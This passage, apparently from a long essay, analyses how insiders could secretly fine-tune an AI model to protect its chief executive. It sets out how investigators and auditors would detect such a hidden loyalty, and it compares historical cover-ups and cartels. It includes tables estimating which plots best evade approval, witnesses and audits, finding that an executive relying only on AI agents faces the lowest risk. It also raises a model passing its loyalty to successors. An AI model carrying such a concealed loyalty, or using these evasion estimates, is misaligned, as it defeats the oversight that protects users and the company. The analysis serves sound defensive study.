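Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier, similar dispute at OpenAI, where a senior safety executive lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will form their own views about the reason for it. California's rule on the burden of proof is meant for this kind of case, but it helps only people whose original report the law protects.

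### Checking whether the engineer is right

Whoever takes up the report should first copy the relevant records, before anyone on the team learns of the investigation. If the company keeps a second copy of its logs outside the chief executive's control, the investigator should compare the two copies, because a difference would itself be important evidence.

The dataset's change history shows who added the 300 conversations, when, what reason they gave and who approved them. The investigator can then check that reason against a record the suspects don't control. If the history lists an outside supplier as the source, the supplier's files and invoices should account for the same conversations. Suppose the supplier delivered 2,000 conversations and the company's dataset contains 2,300 under the supplier's name. Then somebody inside the company added 300 and mislabelled them, and the engineer's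 suspicion looks much stronger. If the supplier's files contain all 2,300, the engineer may be wrong, or the problem may have started at the supplier.

The training log should show which version of the dataset went into the model. If the conversations never went in, they can't explain how the model behaves. The investigator also needs to use the fingerprints to confirm that the released weights came from that training job.

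If the conversations were used, the company can test their effect by repeating the fine-tuning without them, starting from the same earlier version of the model. If the new model criticises the chief executive as readily as anyone else, the 300 conversations probably caused the reluctance. If it is as reluctant as the original, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the reward or in the text the model first learned from. A company could try this on a smaller model first to save money, though a small model may not pick up the same habit.

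The model's auditors can also use the engineer's suspicion to decide where to look. If fixed questions drew loyal answers 18% of the time for the right name and 6% for others, roughly as in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors would need about 110 answers for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which is an afternoon's work. They would need more answers if they kept repeating a few similar questions. The tip would also have to include the circumstances in which the engineer saw the odd behaviour, as well as the chief executive's name. An engineer should therefore save the exact questions and answers that first seemed strange.

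Auditors also have to choose fair comparisons. Much of what a model has read about its developer's chief executive may come from the company's own publicity, so auditors should ask the model about rival executives and also compare it with its earlier versions.

Evidence of intention has to come from what people wrote and did, because even a clear result wouldn't show that anybody intended it, just as Grok 4's answers didn't. The best evidence would be an instruction, with a name and a date on it, telling an AI agent to write conversations that make the model protect the chief executive. Messages between the chief executive and the approver might also help, as might a record that someone exempted the dataset from review. The absence of such records would be reassuring only if the company could show that its logging was working at the time.

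### When the accusation is wrong

Most reports like this one will probably have an innocent explanation. Suppose a company receives 100 of them in a year and one is about a real plot. If checking the records for each report takes two people three days, the year's checks take 600 days of work, or nearly three full-time jobs, which a large developer can afford. But if it suspended the person named in each report until the check was finished, it would suspend 99 innocent people, and staff would soon stop reporting colleagues they liked.

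The checks will make mistakes too. If they confirm a real plot 80% of the time and wrongly implicate an innocent person 2% of the time, they will on average produce 0.8 correct findings and about two false ones. Someone the first check implicated would have only a 29% chance of being guilty. If a second check with the same error rates, but based on different evidence, also implicated them, that chance would rise to about 94%. However, the two checks together would confirm a real plot only 64% of the time. So it makes sense to restrict a suspect's access to training data after the first check, while continuing to pay them, and to delay any punishment until after the second.

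A false accusation could do lasting harm to an engineer. A rumour that they sabotaged a model for a foreign government may follow them to other AI companies, even after an investigation clears them. Engineers with family abroad would be especially at risk, because colleagues may find such a rumour easier to believe about them. Investigators should tell as few people as possible whom they are examining, and should let the accused explain the records once those records are secured against tampering.

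If a company postponed a release by two weeks for every report, a competitor or a disgruntled employee could hold up its products with a few anonymous messages. Someone involved in a plot might also report a colleague who had begun to ask questions. A better policy is to base the response on evidence that the investigator can confirm independently. A report that identifies a dataset and a date is quick to check and could justify a short delay, while one that merely calls the chief executive untrustworthy could not.

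The law gives some protection against malicious reports. California requires reasonable cause, Illinois requires good faith, and a New York court can make an employee pay the employer's legal costs if the employee's lawsuit had no basis in law or fact. The New York rule covers lawsuits, not reports, but a nervous engineer may not notice the difference. Companies should make clear that nobody will be punished for an honest mistake.

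If the investigator finds that the 300 conversations were a supplier's clumsy attempt to flatter a customer, they should tell the engineer and explain how they found out. The company would still have learned that its approvers let the conversations into a model's training data without asking who wanted them there.

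## How likely is a small determined group to stay hidden?

A plot can stay hidden for a long time when people notice something odd but nobody honest looks into it. The best-documented example is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company, and they weakened many of its machines to read customers' messages. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, reconstructed the story from an internal CIA history, a parallel German account and interviews with former employees.

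### What Crypto AG's engineers noticed

The few people at the company who knew included the chief executives, just one board member and, from 1979, a Swedish mathematician whom the two agencies installed as scientific adviser. Hundreds of other employees designed, sold and repaired the machines without knowing who owned the company.

Several of them still grew suspicious. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, reprinted in the Daily Herald, reports that Peter Frutiger, an engineer, had long suspected the company was working with German intelligence. He apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission, and the chief executive fired him in 1977. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll and quiet.

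A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom American officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, found they could break one machine's code by comparing only 100 characters of a coded message with the original. Caflisch then designed an algorithm so strong that the Americans feared they couldn't read it. The company built 50 machines with it before executives noticed. They went back to the weak version and sold the 50 strong machines to banks. The chief executive eventually told some of the researchers that the company wasn't entirely free to do what it wanted. They took this to mean that the German government had imposed limits, and asked fewer questions. Spoerndli worked there for 16 years, and Caflisch stayed until 1995.

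In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing about the weakened machines. He came home after nine months and began telling Swiss journalists about his suspicions. In 1994 he and Frutiger, whose identity was concealed, appeared in a television report. The chief executive denied everything on air, and the CIA history suggests his performance may have saved the operation. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost at once. The CIA did not sell the company's assets until 2018.

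When the documents came out in 2020, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the rigging was old news and only the details were new (*Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, 2020). So the secret lasted about 25 years if a credible public accusation counts as exposure, and about 50 if exposure requires proof.

The engineers noticed and asked questions, but they asked their managers, and the top manager was part of the operation. The two intelligence services running it also had money and legal cover that a few people at an AI company would lack. German intelligence, for example, secretly paid the $1 million that freed Buehler.

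### Volkswagen and the value of outside testing

Volkswagen's diesel fraud ended sooner, although many more insiders knew. Its software detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. The company eventually admitted that about 11 million cars had the software. When it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, Volkswagen accepted that some engineers had objected to the software in 2006 and that a supervisor had told them to carry on and not get caught.

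Outsiders uncovered the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and in 2014 they reported far more pollution than the official tests had shown. American regulators then pressed the company for an explanation until it confessed in September 2015, about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale in the United States.

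Outside testing may work less well on a model than it did on Volkswagen's cars. The cars' emissions were low only in one narrow situation, so anyone who measured the exhaust on almost any ordinary journey would find the problem. A model with a narrow loyalty behaves badly in only a few situations, and a tester has to find them.

### Cartels, and the secrets missing from every sample

Crypto AG and Volkswagen are only two cases, and people remember them because they were extraordinary. Price-fixing cartels are a much larger sample. In a cartel, companies that should be competing secretly agree on prices, so people at several companies have to keep quiet. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, though few last close to that long. Many broke up within a year, and many others lasted much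 longer than five.

*What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) estimates that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing or being discovered. If that chance stayed constant, about 39% of cartels would survive five years.

A cartel is in some ways harder to hide than an implanted loyalty, because its members have to keep coordinating for as long as it lasts and customers can see the prices. An engineer might finish altering a model in a few weeks and would then only have to keep quiet.

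Like ACFE's fraud figures, the cartel figures mostly cover cases that somebody caught. Harrington and Wei show that 15% is the chance that a cartel ends in a given year for any reason, though many economists have mistakenly cited it as the chance that the authorities will catch the cartel. Suppose 17% of cartels end each year. If the authorities catch 16% a year, they will eventually catch about 94% of all cartels. If they catch only 1% a year and the other 16% collapse unnoticed, they will eventually catch about 6%. The cartels they caught would have lasted equally long, on average, in both cases, so nobody could tell from those cartels alone how many had escaped.

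Economists have tried other ways to estimate the number of undetected cartels. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) borrows a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If few of the second batch have marks, the population must be much larger than the first catch. The method suggests that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the companies that join cartels. Most published estimates of the share of cartels uncovered lie between 10% and 33%, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*.

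The method needs a long record of caught offenders, some caught more than once, and no such record exists for implanted loyalties. If nobody ever exposes one, that could mean nobody has implanted any, or that every plot has stayed hidden.

### Grimes's formula for keeping a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a conspiracy could last. Grimes wanted to test popular theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, which would need thousands of people to keep a secret. If p is the chance that any one conspirator gives the secret away in a year, N the number of conspirators and t the number of years, the chance of exposure L is:

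L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets gives the chance of at least one leak in a year, and works like the formulas for approvers and witnesses. Grimes treats this chance as the expected number of leaks a year and multiplies it by t. The exponential then gives the chance of no leak in t years, assuming that leaks happen independently and at a steady rate.

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and used the lowest resulting value, about 4 in a million, to be generous to the conspirators. At that value, a secret shared by five people has about a 0.01% chance of being exposed within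 five years.

The result depends heavily on how many people Grimes counted as conspirators. For PRISM he counted the agency's entire staff, although most of them presumably knew nothing about the programme. The last row of the table repeats the calculation for the FBI with only the 28 analysts who examined hair samples.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per million people a year | Chance of exposure for five people over five years |
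|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 | 0.01% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 | 0.01% |
| FBI forensics, all forensic staff | 500 | 6 | 245 | 0.6% |
| FBI forensics, hair analysts only | 28 | 6 | about 4,400 | 10% |

A formula whose answer can change a thousandfold with the headcount is not much use for forecasting. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticises the inflated headcounts and adds that three such different scandals are a poor basis for a general rule. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, argues that nobody can estimate p, because plots that stay secret may differ from exposed ones in the ways that keep them secret, such as choosing members more carefully or threatening them more harshly. Grimes accepts that relying on exposed cases might make p too high, but thinks the generous headcounts more than offset this.

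Ross also objects that leaks are not independent. Someone who has kept a secret for ten years will probably keep it for an eleventh, and a powerful conspirator can frighten the others into silence. Not every leak exposes a plot, since few people would believe a drunken confession to a stranger in a bar.

The original paper also had a mathematical error in its version for groups whose members die off, which implied that the chance of a secret having come out could fall over time. This is impossible, and Grimes fixed it in a *Correction* (2016) that March. The version for groups of constant size, used in the table, did not change. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the numbers Grimes had put into that version "completely unsupportable".

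Still, the formula is useful for small groups. Ross calculates that even 100 conspirators would have only a 4% chance of exposure in a century. The argument that "somebody would have talked" is therefore very weak for five people at an AI company, though it is a good argument against a faked moon landing.

Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's more relevant observation that the people who exposed Grimes's three scandals weren't conspirators. Edward Snowden, who revealed PRISM, and the whistleblowers at Tuskegee and the FBI all worked for the organisations involved and found out what others were doing. A forecast of whether an implanted loyalty will stay hidden should therefore start with the number of people outside the conspiracy who could discover it.

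### A simple model of reporting

Suppose each witness has a 30% chance of noticing a trace of the plot and recognising it as suspicious, a 30% chance of then reporting it, and a 50% chance that someone acts on the report. Each witness then has a 4.5% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5) of exposing the plot. The chance that at least one of N witnesses exposes it is 1 − (1 − 0.045)^N, or 60% for 20 witnesses and 13% for three. It takes about 15 witnesses to reach an even chance and about 50 to reach 90%.

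These inputs are guesses. The 30% reporting rate is well above the 9% in the experiment on students. At 9%, the chance of exposure would fall to 24% with 20 witnesses and 4% with three.

### Four plots compared

The next table combines this model with vetting and approval for four kinds of plot. All the inputs are illustrative. Approval has a 60% chance of working against a lone engineer, assuming an honest approver who has a 20% chance of catching each of four malicious changes. In the other plots, the approver either belongs to the group or answers to the executive, so approval has only a 5% chance of working.

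| | Lone engineer | Three people, including the approver | Executive who orders staff to do it | Executive who uses only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that vetting stops each plotter | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance that approval catches the plot | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Number of witnesses | 8 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Chance that records expose it | not counted | not counted | not counted | 2% |
| **Chance that something stops or exposes the plot** | **74%** | **29%** | **62%** | **7%** |

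The lone engineer must get past all three channels to succeed. The probability of passing vetting is 0.95, of getting past the approver 0.4, and of escaping eight witnesses 0.69. Multiplying these gives a 26% chance of success and a 74% chance of failure. For the group, vetting has three chances to catch a member, and we assume that stopping one member stops the plot.

The three-person group is much less likely to be exposed than the lone engineer, even though it has more people who could talk. Recruiting the approver disables the strongest check, and the group also works in front of fewer colleagues. The calculation leaves out confessions. If each of the three had a 5% chance of confessing or letting something slip, the group's risk of exposure would rise from 29% to 39%, still far below the lone engineer's.

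The executive with staff has more authority than anyone in the group but is about twice as likely as the group to be exposed, because the staff who carry out the orders are also witnesses. If AI replaces the staff, the executive's risk of exposure falls from 62% to 7%.

Changing the inputs one at a time gives a better idea of what matters.

| Change | Lone engineer | Group of three | Executive with staff | Executive with AI |
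|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Vetting stops 10% of staff instead of 5% | 75% | 40% | 62% | 7% |
| Approval catches a lone engineer 20% of the time | 47% | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Witnesses report 9% of the time | 66% | 22% | 28% | 7% |
| An approver the plotters can't choose or overrule catches the last three plots 40% of the time | 74% | 55% | 76% | 41% |
| Someone outside the executive's control searches the records, with a 25% chance of finding any plot | 80% | 47% | 72% | 29% |

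Better vetting barely changes the lone engineer's risk of exposure and has no effect on the executives' risk. For the executive with staff, the risk depends most on whether witnesses speak up. Only the last two changes make much difference for an executive who uses AI. Together they would raise that executive's risk to 55%, because both would give somebody outside the plot a real chance to look at what the executive was doing.

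The order of the four plots is also less certain than it looks in the first table. With a weaker approver, the lone engineer becomes less likely to fail than the executive with staff. But the executive who uses only AI has the lowest risk in every row.

### Why the channels fail together

The calculation multiplies the chances as if the channels were independent, but one cause can disable several of them. At Crypto AG, for example, the same chief executive could hire and fire engineers, reject their designs and answer their complaints.

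This can matter a lot for reporting. In the model, each report separately has a 50% chance of being acted on. Suppose instead that all reports go to one person, who has a 50% chance of being willing to act on any of them and otherwise ignores them all. The chance that 20 witnesses expose the plot then falls from 60% to 42%, and even 1,000 witnesses couldn't raise it above 50%. With three witnesses the chance hardly changes, because there would seldom be more than one report. If every report also went to a second person, who decided independently, the chance for 20 witnesses would rise to 64%. A second place to report therefore helps most at companies with many potential witnesses.

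Vetting can also fail for a shared reason, such as all three members being loyal to the same boss. If vetters would either catch all three or miss all three, the group's overall risk falls from 29% to 21%.

Sometimes one channel helps another. An approver who rejects a strange dataset may mention it to a colleague, who then remembers something else. A witness who names the principal makes the AI easier to audit, and vetting files may help an investigator understand a payment. The model leaves out these interactions, so it may underestimate the risk to plotters at a company where the people running the channels talk to each other.

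Plotters can also adapt to the controls. An executive who knows that ordering staff to do the work carries a 62% risk may wait until AI can do it. A lone engineer may look for a friendly approver. People will tend to attempt the plots that the controls are worst at catching, so an average over every imaginable plot would tend to overstate how well the controls work.

### Deterrence

However, the risk of exposure will deter some people from trying. Suppose an engineer would regard exposure, with prison and the end of a career, as equivalent to losing $10 million. If q is the chance of exposure, a bribe is worth taking only if it exceeds $10 million × q/(1 − q). A lone engineer with a 74% chance of exposure would need about $28 million. Each member of a group of three, with a 29% chance, would need about $4 million, so a foreign state could buy all three for less than half the price of the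 lone engineer. An executive facing a 7% risk would need to value success only about a thirteenth as much as they feared exposure.

These calculations assume that people know the risk of being caught. In practice, as with the polygraph, people act on what they believe the risk to be, so a company can deter them by telling staff that it reviews training changes and stores the logs securely. But staff who see a strange dataset go through without question may conclude that the risk is low.

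Evidence from cartels suggests that deterrence can matter more than detection. Davies and Ormosi cautiously estimate that deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as the authorities remove by catching cartels. In *Does enforcement deter cartels?*, Bos, Davies and colleagues found fewer extreme overcharges among illegal cartels than among historical cartels that were legal. They interpret this as the first tentative confirmation that enforcement deters cartels. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* found that existing international cartels also became significantly more likely to end after the authorities stepped up their work against them in 1995.

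Companies join cartels for profit, but some plotters have other motives. Most of the executives who ran the Crypto AG operation took no payment beyond their salaries, because they believed in what they were doing. The threat of prison may also do little to deter an intelligence officer who never leaves their own country, although it can still frighten the engineer that officer is trying to recruit.

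Competition authorities also use leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the penalty for a cartel member that confesses. Harrington and Wei point out that a company has little to lose by confessing once its cartel has collapsed, because it has no more cartel profits to protect. Prosecutors could make a similar offer to the first engineer who reveals an implanted loyalty. Each member of a group of three would then have to worry that one of the others might confess first, but an executive who used only AI would not face that risk.

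### Exposure before and after release

A 62% chance of exposure is less reassuring if much of it comes after the company has released the model. Vetting and approval can stop a plot before release, but a witness may take months to become suspicious and an investigation may take months more. If half of the successful reports led to exposure only after release, the chance of stopping the plot before release would be 68% for the lone engineer, 24% for the group, 34% for the executive with staff and 6% for the executive with AI. The executive with staff benefits most from the delay, because nearly all of that executive's risk of exposure comes from witnesses.

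How much the delay matters depends on what the principal wants. Hagen notes that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they achieve their purpose. A loyalty meant to influence one election or one military decision might need only a few weeks, but one meant to give an executive lasting power has to survive for years, probably through several new models.

Repeated attempts would add to the risk of exposure. If the group had to implant the loyalty in each of four generations of models, with a separate 29% risk each time, its total risk would reach 75%. For the executive with AI, the total would be 25%. Both totals are probably too high, because a method that escaped notice once is more likely to escape it again. If an AI system passed its loyalty on to its successors, the plotters also would not have to repeat the work themselves.

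Late exposure still lets the company withdraw the model and check any others that the same people worked on. Customers can also review the decisions they made using the model. But they have to believe the accusation and be willing to switch products. Iran, for example, imprisoned a Crypto AG salesman on suspicion that the company's machines were rigged, then went back to buying them.
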